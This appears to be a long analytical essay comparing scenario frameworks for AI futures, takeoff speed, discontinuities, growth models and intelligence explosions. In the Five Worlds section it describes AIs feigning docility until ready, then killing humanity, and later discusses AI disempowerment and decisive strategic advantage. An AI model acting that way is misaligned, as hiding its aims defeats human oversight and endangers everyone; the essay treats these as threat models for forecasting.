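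Some of the classifications look doubtful. The chemical industry appears twice in the list, reaching transformation in a scenario set running from 2004 to 2020 but only new equilibrium in one running from 2011 to 2021. Both could be right, since each set measures change from its own starting date. However, the 2004 set's transformation scenario included major breakthroughs that reduced dependence on hydrocarbons, and in 2020 the industry still made most of its products from oil and gas.

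Hines and colleagues classify the lodging industry as having moved from baseline to collapse between 2009 and 2020, yet they also write that the major hotel companies survived Airbnb and operate much as they did before. The mismatch probably arises because the period ended in the first year of the pandemic, so an end date of 2019 or 2023 might have given a different answer.

The team's own work also makes up a large part of the sample. Hines found 21 usable sets among his past projects. Of the 25 finished sets, eight came from the team, and four of those eight domains transformed. Only one of the other 17 did, South African politics between 1992 and 2002, so the 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the team's four cases. Industries that are about to change may be more likely to hire consultants, or people may more readily recognise a transformation that they described in advance. The list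 is consistent with either explanation.

A change correctly classed as a "transformation" may still be small. The transformation of knowledge work that the team described was complete two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To classify the years since then, the same people would have to set a new baseline and use "transformation" again for whatever AI does to office work.

### Equal odds?

Dator claimed that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. If that were also true of these archetypes, about six of the 24 finished domains with a clear classification would have landed in each. Three landed in baseline, seven in collapse, nine in new equilibrium and five in transformation. Equal odds would produce a spread at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the finished domains don't refute equal odds, but they are too few to support them. The full 78 are spread much less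 evenly, but most of them had not finished, which keeps the number of transformations down.

All 25 finished sets covered between 10 and 16 years, whereas Dator was talking about the long run. If Hines and colleagues are right that archetypes are stages in a cycle, their long-run odds would be equal only if each stage lasted equally long. A domain that typically spent 30 years in baseline, 15 in new equilibrium and 5 in transformation would be in baseline 60 per cent of the time.

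Futures that span long periods are also difficult to describe with only one label. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which imagines civilisation a thousand years from now, assigns Dator's archetypes to its scenarios but combines two archetypes for some of them. It labels one scenario "growth/collapse" because both happen at some point during the thousand years. Another, with a scarcity economy under a single ruler, is "discipline/collapse" because power becomes concentrated at the same time as most people's lives get worse.

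Hines and colleagues replace Dator's "discipline" category with "new equilibrium" and treat discipline as a values-driven type of transformation. More data sorted into their categories would therefore not settle Dator's claim. Testing it would require sorting all the scenarios again, using his original categories.

### Scenarios of AI and scenarios of society

With AI, it can also be unclear what an archetype applies to. "Growth" could mean that AI keeps improving or that the economy does. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes writing two separate sets of scenarios, one about how AI might develop and one about the setting it might enter, which could be anything from the whole world to a small group. The user then "injects" the AI scenarios into the settings.

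They support this with the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard filed for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The bomb arrived at the end of a world war, as Europe was splitting into two blocs. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if several countries had built it in the early 1930s, during the Depression, with Hitler coming to power and Japan pursuing an empire in Asia. There might have been short, devastating nuclear wars, or fear of the weapon might have pushed governments into better diplomacy.

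They don't claim to know which. They argue that someone in the 1930s who understood only the physics could not have foreseen the Cold War, and this seems right. But knowing that a technology's effects depend on the society around it isn't enough to predict those effects, which is the hard part of injection.

Their worked example is much smaller. It concerns an AI tool that groups related research from different fields, and it uses a two-by-two matrix with one axis for technology (whether the tool is advanced) and one for society (whether universities push for interdisciplinary work). Even an excellent tool makes little difference in a university that keeps its departments apart, but it could speed up collaboration and perhaps help create new fields in one that has already begun to break down those barriers.

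This works well as long as the technology is small compared with its setting. A university stays roughly the same after it buys some software. More powerful technologies change the setting as they arrive, as nuclear weapons did. Virmajoki and Laakkonen say that technology and society influence each other, but the table treats them as independent.

They also apply Dator's archetypes to AI and find that the archetype that fits depends on whose perspective one takes. Rapid progress could be growth for the technology and collapse for the labour market. They write that "nothing is a collapse in itself", only from the point of view of people in some context, and ask readers to consider what 1945 meant to different groups around the world.

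This goes too far for human extinction, because nobody would be left to have another point of view, but it is a useful correction for anything less. Hines and colleagues instead classify from the point of view of the domain, so a company's collapse is still a collapse even if its customers benefit. Either approach can work if the writer says which one they are using. Classifying the AI scenarios and the society scenarios separately would give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, such as "AI grows while the labour market collapses".

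### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, starts from AI instead. It follows the example of Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to some unsolved problems in computing and cryptography. Aaronson and Barak derive their five worlds from a short tree of questions.

- Does AI run out of steam fairly soon? If so, the result is **AI-Fizzle**.
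- If it doesn't, does civilisation recognisably continue?
  - If it continues and the change is mostly for the better, the result is **Futurama**. If the change is mostly for the worse, it is **AI-Dystopia**.
  - If it does not continue and things go well for humans, the result is **Singularia**. If they go badly, it is **Paperclipalypse**.

In AI-Fizzle, AI still matters but disappoints, as nuclear power did. It may cost too much to make reliable, and humans remain cheaper for most jobs. In Futurama, AI is comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, but people still use it as a tool, and it reduces poverty. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but with mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite. It also removes an old protection against tyranny, because AI can replace human subordinates who might refuse orders.

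In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs humans to provide data, hardware or energy, and it improves itself ever faster. In Singularia the AIs act like benevolent gods toward humans, while in Paperclipalypse they kill them, whether from hostility or indifference. Aaronson and Barak describe the usual version of Paperclipalypse as extremely abrupt, with AIs that decide within milliseconds to kill everyone. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected in the comments that the goal doesn't have to be so odd or simple. He argued that an AI with thousands of desires would be just as deadly if none of them required living humans.

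The tree has some clear advantages over the archetypes. Its questions are directly about AI and come in a fixed order, and extinction has its own category. The categories also matter for decisions about regulation. In AI-Fizzle, regulation is not very important. Futurama needs antitrust and open-science rules to keep it from becoming AI-Dystopia. Singularia would need no regulation, and in Paperclipalypse anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced ban would at best delay extinction. One reader noticed that the tree also explains why some people who worry about AI talk past each other, since one camp is trying to reach Futurama and avoid AI-Dystopia, while another is trying to reach Singularia and avoid Paperclipalypse.

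But a government can only use the list of policies if it knows which world it is heading for, and the tree sorts worlds by how they end. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* makes this criticism, arguing that two worlds could differ only in a single decision by one person and still have opposite outcomes. The commenter adds that choosing five extreme examples makes the categories look well separated, when the boundaries between them may be very complicated.

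In Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse scenario, AIs that are not yet ready to carry out their plan pretend to be docile tools, "as in the 'Futurama' scenario", and wait. Until they act, nobody could tell Paperclipalypse, the worst of all the futures, from Futurama, the best of the ordinary ones, by watching how the AIs behave.

Good and bad are also matters of opinion, as Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. The same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism has been a triumph. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Another reader said the list lacked a future that changes everything quickly and is a complex mixture of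 good and bad. Impagliazzo's worlds avoid this difficulty because they correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another. Aaronson and Barak don't claim to cover every case, and they think humanity could move between worlds or end up in a mixture of them.

They assign no probabilities, but forecasters on Metaculus have. *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) collects forecasts of the situation in 2050. The 245 participants gave Futurama 29.9 per cent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 and Singularia 18.3, which leaves about a quarter for everything else. They evidently don't share Dator's belief in equal odds. The most useful number is probably the sum for Futurama and AI-Dystopia, 56.2 per cent, because it depends only on whether AI fizzles and whether civilisation recognisably continues. The nearly even split between those two worlds may depend as much on the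 forecasters' values as on AI.

### When collapse means monopoly

Businesses have also taken up the archetypes. *Unlocking Possibilities*, a marketing product from the accounting and consulting firm EY, offers executives "four futures of AI" for 2030. It shows how far the vocabulary has spread, but it isn't evidence about AI.

In "growth", AI agents steadily improve and take over much back-office work. In "transform", artificial general intelligence arrives and companies reorganise around it. In "constraint", trading systems malfunction and medical AI misdiagnoses patients, so adoption slows and regulation tightens. "Collapse" follows a major technological breakthrough that lets one entity dominate the AI market. EY advises companies to prepare for collapse by using several suppliers and owning their data.

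A monopoly of this kind would hurt competitors and probably customers, but the scenario described doesn't require anything to collapse, and the winning company would grow more successfully than any before it. Under Dator's definitions, the scenario would most likely be continued growth, or transformation if the breakthrough were large enough.

*The Workflow as Medium* (2025), a paper on creative work with AI, uses "collapse" differently, to mean a loss of trust when opaque AI systems fail. It uses "discipline" for a very efficient society in which paternalistic AI puts stability before people's freedom to act, and "transformation" for a society that non-human intelligence helps to govern.

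| | What "collapse" means | What "transformation" means |
|---|---|---|
| **Dator** | Extinction, or a lower stage of development | Technology turns humanity into something new |
| **Hines and colleagues** | A system stuck in dysfunction, such as a recession | A new system with new rules |
| **Virmajoki and Laakkonen** | Whatever is a collapse for the people in a given context | AI fundamentally changes society and how people relate to machines |
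| ***The Workflow as Medium*** | People lose trust in AI after it fails | Non-human intelligence shares in government |
| **EY** | One entity dominates the AI market | General AI reshapes organisations |

Because of these differences, numbers from one scheme can't be applied to another. In the Hines study, seven of the 25 finished domains (28 per cent) ended in collapse, but this doesn't mean that the AI monopoly in EY's collapse scenario has a 28 per cent chance of happening. EY also polled industry leaders, and in the first count half of them chose "growth" as the most likely future. They were choosing among EY's four futures, so we can't infer much from their answers about how likely they think collapse is in Dator's sense.

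The familiar names also make a set look more complete than it is. Dator's four categories include human extinction, although in the same category as a return to simple living. EY keeps four similar labels but uses "collapse" for monopoly, which leaves no category for an AI catastrophe worse than misdiagnoses and market malfunctions. An executive who had prepared for all four could reasonably feel ready for anything without having considered such a catastrophe.

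Writers could avoid most of the confusion by saying what collapses. "The labour market collapses" and "one company controls the AI market" are both clear, and both could happen in the same year.

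## What do speed and discontinuity mean as axes of AI takeoff?

People use "fast takeoff" to mean different things. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett complains that when he asks people who argue for a slow or fast takeoff what they mean, they give definitions he hadn't expected. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, objected to the original "hard takeoff" view, yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. He rejects the idea that one project will leave the rest of the world behind, which is a claim about who leads rather than how fast change happens.

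Speed refers to how long takeoff lasts, or how quickly some measure of progress grows during it. Continuity refers to whether progress stays close to its earlier trend or jumps above it. A takeoff can be fast or discontinuous without being both, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

### Time from human level to superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates a gradual rise from a sharp one, which his four families of futures did not. He measures takeoff speed by the clock time between a roughly human-level system and strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

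He based these classes on what people could do in the time available. In a slow takeoff, governments can react and engineers can test each system before building a slightly more powerful one. In a fast takeoff, nobody has time for either, so the outcome depends heavily on the project where the takeoff begins.

The classes have gaps between them, since a takeoff of three weeks is too long to be fast and too short to be moderate. The moderate class is also so wide that it includes takeoffs of three months and of eight years, which call for very different plans. The imaginary ministry in the first section asked whether takeoff would last less than a year, a cutoff that falls inside the moderate class.

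It is also hard to say when takeoff starts and ends. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a blog post about disagreements over AI risk, calls both of Bostrom's endpoints "very slippery". People who expect artificial general intelligence within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind, so they place the start of takeoff earlier, which makes takeoff look longer. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in each of the next ten years and still disagree about how long takeoff lasts.

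The post suggests instead measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields of physical technology such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. On the fast view, AI first spends some months improving itself, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or perhaps just not to slow down.

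This measure shows why speed matters. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader can probably dominate everyone else. But the measure would give poor warning, because on the fast view physical technology barely changes while AI becomes vastly superhuman. A government that tracked only batteries and robots would find out too late to do much.

Another proposal, from the researcher Tobias Baumann, is to track how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of the world's economic activity. This doesn't require identifying a moment when AI becomes "human-level", which is an advantage if AI surpasses people in some skills long before it does in others. Baumann also allows for measures of time other than calendar time, such as one that runs faster when society is changing faster.

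### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom explains the length of a takeoff with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays the same, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, lists his judgements about recalcitrance. He thinks it is high for organisations, because people put vast effort into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It could be very low for AI, because a project might lack only one last insight and, after finding it, could buy more hardware and let its system read the whole internet. Optimization power should also rise, first because a human-level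 system would attract investment, and later because the system would do most of the work itself. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

A commenter on the guide doubted that such easy gains would still be there, since a system that could read very fast would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This was a good objection, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of internet text from the start. A sudden jump from that source later is therefore unlikely.

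Bostrom gives no units for any of the terms in his formula, so nobody can use it to calculate the length of a takeoff. The guide describes the formula as true by definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, defends him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, noting that he offered his equations "for illustration only".

The formula shows how assumptions about effort and difficulty shape the growth curve. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes it as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. He lets optimization power grow with the system's own intelligence, so that O = αI + β, where β is the contribution of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, O/R approaches a constant and growth becomes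 linear. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, a case Benthall did not work out in detail, growth is faster than exponential.

Benthall's further argument against an intelligence explosion is that prediction, an essential part of intelligence, has limits. A system can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or run faster than its hardware allows, and it needs data from the outside world. The first two limits are real, but they are weak evidence against an explosion unless AI is already close to them, since a system could far surpass any human before reaching them. His point about data is stronger, because some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is.

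Benthall is less convincing on two other points. He writes that Bostrom does not mention recalcitrance rising with intelligence, but according to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects diminishing returns from several routes to greater intelligence. Benthall also provisionally accepts that any system whose intelligence grows exponentially is in an explosion. That would include a system whose intelligence grows by 2 per cent a year and takes 35 years to double.

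### Doubling times of world output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that measures world output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

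A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent, a rate no large economy has sustained for long. According to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, Christiano compares a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but "10x-100x faster".

Barnett adds a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year, so the axis needs three values. He calls this possibility "no takeoff" and suggests it might mean that growth never exceeds about 30 per cent a year. Humanity could still build superintelligent computers in such a world.

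AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether the world economy has ever had a fast takeoff in this sense. For every doubling in estimates of past world output, it checked whether output had already doubled in no more than four times as long. In two cases, it apparently had not. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time agriculture began, after probably more than 24,000 years without a doubling.

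The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so a fast takeoff would be the first exception in about 5,000 years. The two earlier exceptions are weak evidence either way, because they depend on guesses about the output of people who left no records.

Economic output has a serious drawback as a measure of AI takeoff because it reflects only AI's effects on the economy. If an AI system disempowered humanity before companies had made much use of it, growth could look normal until that point.

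### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

How doubling times change depends on the type of growth curve. In the equations below, Y is output (or any other measure of progress), t is time in years, and a is a number that sets the initial growth rate.

- **Exponential:** dY/dt = aY. The growth rate never changes, so every doubling takes the same time.
- **Logistic:** dY/dt = aY(1 − Y/K). Growth starts out almost exponential, then slows as Y approaches a ceiling, K.
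- **Hyperbolic:** dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where b is greater than zero. The growth rate is aY^b, so it rises as output rises, and each doubling is quicker than the last.

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If output starts at Y0, solving the equation gives Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − abt. The right-hand side falls steadily to zero at t* = 1/(a·b·Y0^b), and Y^(−b) can only be zero if Y is infinite.

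With a = 0.03, b = 0.5 and Y0 = 1, output grows at 3 per cent a year at first and at 6 per cent by the time it has quadrupled. Output becomes infinite at t* = 1/(0.03 × 0.5), or about 67 years. The table compares this with an exponential curve and a logistic curve whose growth also starts at about 3 per cent a year.

| Output grows from | Exponential (years) | Logistic, ceiling of 100 (years) | Hyperbolic, b = 0.5 (years) |
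|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 6.9 |
| 16 to 32 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 4.9 |
| 32 to 64 | 23.1 | 44.3 | 3.5 |
| 64 to 128 | 23.1 | Never | 2.4 |

The first doubling takes only four months longer on the logistic curve than on the exponential one. Someone with slightly noisy data from those years could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone where it was. The same is true of AI, and both optimists and sceptics tend to forget it.

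No real quantity becomes infinite, so t* is best understood as a date by which some factor outside the equation must have slowed growth. One of Bostrom's illustrative curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he notes that its assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

### Growth explosions

Economists use a related classification from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as on a hyperbolic curve. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* also lists two milder possibilities, that AI could reduce growth or that it could permanently raise growth to a new steady rate, as the Industrial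 Revolution did.

Aghion, Jones and Jones get a Type I explosion by assuming that machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving. Ignoring wear and tear on the machines, the growth rate is then g + sA, where A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate and s is the share of output that people invest. If g is 2 per cent and sA starts at 2 per cent, the economy grows at 4 per cent today, 6 per cent in 35 years and 10 per cent in 70. This counts as an explosion, but most people living through it would probably just think the economy was doing well.

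A Type II explosion can follow if machines also take over the production of ideas. Better technology then makes more machines, which find more ideas, and the equation becomes hyperbolic. The outcome depends on whether earlier ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains this in terms of returns to scale. The growth rate fades towards zero if returns are decreasing, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if they are increasing.

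Machines may not have to do every task for growth to explode. In one version of the model, they do half the tasks in producing goods and half in producing ideas, and growth still explodes if ideas raise output strongly enough. Charles Jones has since noted that the last step of the published proof was wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. The result also requires that machines can make up for scarce human labour fairly easily. If they can't, the tasks that still need people hold back everything else, and growth doesn't explode until machines do all of them.

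If designing a house takes as long as building it, and AI makes only the design instantaneous, a firm can finish at most twice as many houses, however good the designs are. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War while economic growth has not accelerated. They also think good ideas may be running out, in which case AI could be better at finding them but, in their fishing analogy, "would not change what is in the pond". Innovation could also taper off if each invention immediately displaced the last, because nobody would earn anything from the human part of research.

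The types describe how a curve ends, but not how soon. The hyperbolic curve in the table takes 67 years, even though it is a Type II explosion, the most extreme kind in the scheme.

### A smooth takeoff can be fast

Christiano's slow test requires a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. Once "before" is defined, whether a hyperbolic curve passes depends only on b. If the two doublings may overlap, every hyperbolic curve passes, which makes the test useless. AI Impacts sensibly requires the slower doubling to finish before the faster one begins.

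On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If a doubling takes one year, the one before it took 2^b years, and all earlier ones took longer. The curve is therefore slow if 2^b is at most 4, that is, if b is at most 2.

With b = 0.5, it passes easily. Output doubles in the four years from about year 53 to year 57, and the first one-year doubling begins in year 63. With b = 3 and the same initial growth rate of 3 per cent, the first doubling takes 9.7 years, the second 1.2 years and the third eight weeks, and output becomes infinite after 11.1 years. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling took eight years, so this takeoff is fast, even though the curve has no jump.

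AI can also cause a fast takeoff without hyperbolic growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy with one part driven by AI and another driven by everything else. Because the AI part starts tiny, it can grow for years without affecting the total much, and then quickly come to dominate it.

A reply in the same discussion calculates how quickly AI output would have to grow for this to happen. If AI and human work can fully replace each other and AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to equal human output, which together with ordinary human growth had already doubled the total, so the takeoff is slow.

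If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. By then, even with ordinary human growth, world output has risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. AI output itself follows the same steady exponential trend throughout.

### Measuring a discontinuity

Katja Grace and her research group AI Impacts define a discontinuity as progress far above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and measure it in years. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which something stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

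AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new value surprising, which is a matter of judgement.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, chess programs and deaths from syphilis. Twenty had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 15 had one of a hundred or more. Many of these jumps were in patchy data, and only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

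| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *SS Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
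| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives per weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some of these came from crossing a threshold. Early aeroplanes improved gradually, but none could cross an ocean until its range reached about 1,600 miles. By then planes were much faster than ships, so the transatlantic speed record jumped suddenly. Anyone following both range and speed could have predicted the jump. AI progress might jump in the same way if automating a task has no value until a system can do every step.

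Years are a strange unit for the size of a jump, because the result depends on how slow progress was before. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as effective, so the jump to nuclear weapons equaled an enormous number of years. If some measure of AI ability doubled every six months, a two-year jump would be a sixteenfold increase, but AI Impacts would not count it because it falls short of ten years. The ministry would need a much lower threshold.

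A technology can also be discontinuous on one measure but not on others. The first transatlantic telegraph, which failed after about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in cost. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend for particular product features and 0.7 for other measures. AI could likewise jump on one benchmark without suddenly becoming more capable overall.

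### How rare are large jumps?

Large, robust jumps appeared in 32 per cent of the trends. AI Impacts chose these trends because they seemed likely to contain such jumps, so this is an upper limit for technology in general. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, it assumes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

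Even these lower figures cover a technology's whole recorded history. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1 per cent chance of one in any given decade. This rate is a reasonable starting point for AI, but only a starting point, because many of the years in the data come from ancient times, when there were few inventors and hardly any records.

The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Chess programs improved so regularly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made researchers take deep learning seriously in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in labelling images, though there were only two years of results to compare it with. Neither trend included AI that could do AI research, so they are weak evidence about how progress would go once AI can.

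The result can also depend on which curve one extrapolates. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Growth did not continue along the hyperbola, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.

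Discontinuities and changes in speed often occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discontinuity of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a discontinuity would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

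### Two axes, four combinations

CeSIA treats speed and continuity as separate axes, and uses continuity to measure surprise. World output can illustrate all four combinations of fast or slow and continuous or discontinuous takeoff, using Christiano's test to judge speed and AI Impacts' ten-year threshold to identify jumps.

| | No jump | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Output follows the hyperbola with b = 0.5 | Output grows at 3 per cent a year, rises by half in one year (a jump of almost 13 years), then grows at 20 per cent for five years before it first doubles in one |
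| **Fast** | Output follows the hyperbola with b = 3 | Output grows at 3 per cent a year, then doubles in one year (a jump of 22 years) |

CeSIA also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with hyperbolic growth. This brings back some of the confusion its two axes were meant to remove. An exponential curve that doubles every week is fast, while the hyperbola in the top left-hand cell takes two-thirds of a century.

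A takeoff with no jump could also still surprise people. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress, and he admits that this depends on which period they extrapolate from. Someone who extrapolated the economic growth of the 1700s would have badly underestimated growth in the 1800s.

On the curve with b = 3, growth rises from 3 per cent a year to about 11 per cent in year eight, with no surprising data points. An economist who assumed that growth would stay at 11 per cent would expect output to double in another six and a half years. It would actually double in less than three, and the curve would reach infinity about five months later.

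## Which other axes separate one takeoff scenario from another?

A growth curve shows how quickly AI or the economy improves, but not what drives the improvement, who is ahead or what the rest of the world looks like at the time. Scenario writers use other axes for these. One way to test such an axis is to try to write two scenarios that differ only on that axis. If nobody can, it probably duplicates another axis.

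### Intelligence explosions

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The simplest version of the axis is whether such an intelligence explosion happens.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also distinguish scenarios by what AI has to improve. They describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better training algorithms and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. They expect the loops to start in that order, with each adding to those before it, which gives three kinds of explosion.

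| Explosion | Loops it needs | Slowest step | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Software | Training new models (about three months) | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| **AI-technology** | Software and chip technology | Printing new chips (many months) | About 75% | 10^18 times |
| **Full-stack** | All three | Building chip factories (years) | About 90% | 10^23 times |

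Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. It had been growing about tenfold a year, so the last column amounts to 12, 18 and 23 years of progress at that pace.

As in the growth models of the previous section, progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. If the output less than doubles, progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research and then slows down. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range extends well below 1, so a chance of about 50 per cent that software progress keeps accelerating seems fair. They call all these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

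*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the usual doubts about an explosion, including diminishing returns, physical bottlenecks and weak evidence that growth would accelerate at all. Most of these are reasons to expect a weaker explosion, which is hard to classify. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's estimate that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten. Even ten would put AI only nine years ahead of the trend, short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Davidson and colleagues deliberately set no minimum speed for an explosion, so anyone who classifies scenarios by whether one occurs has to choose a minimum.

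This axis is hard to vary without also varying speed. Suppose several companies build human-level AI in 2030 and let it do all their research. In one scenario each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and in the other the problems get harder just fast enough to keep progress steady. Within a year or two, progress will be faster in the first scenario than in the second.

Two scenarios could both take five years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence but differ in the feedback loop that drives progress. In one, AI systems improve their own software in existing data centres, and satellite photographs would show little. In the other, robots spend those years building mines, power stations and chip factories. Davidson and colleagues complain that strategists have given little thought to futures like the second, in which vastly superhuman AI comes only after a long industrial expansion.

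### Polarity and decisive strategic advantage

Polarity describes how many actors are at the front. In a unipolar takeoff one AI system or organisation gets far ahead of all the others, and in a multipolar takeoff several stay roughly level. For example, when a company finishes a superhuman system, its closest rival might need two more years in a unipolar takeoff, while in a multipolar one two rivals might finish equally good systems the same month.

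Whether a takeoff is unipolar or multipolar depends on which actors one counts. If three American companies are equally advanced and every other country is years behind, the takeoff is multipolar among companies but unipolar among countries.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a stronger condition than a lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes Bostrom's definition, a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder may choose not to use it. The advantage doesn't have to be military, because a country whose economy outgrew all the others combined could have one without attacking anybody.

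Nobody knows how large a lead a decisive advantage requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sensibly states its assumption that getting such an advantage requires advanced AI but is possible for an American national project. A reader who thinks it is much harder can then see which scenarios to drop.

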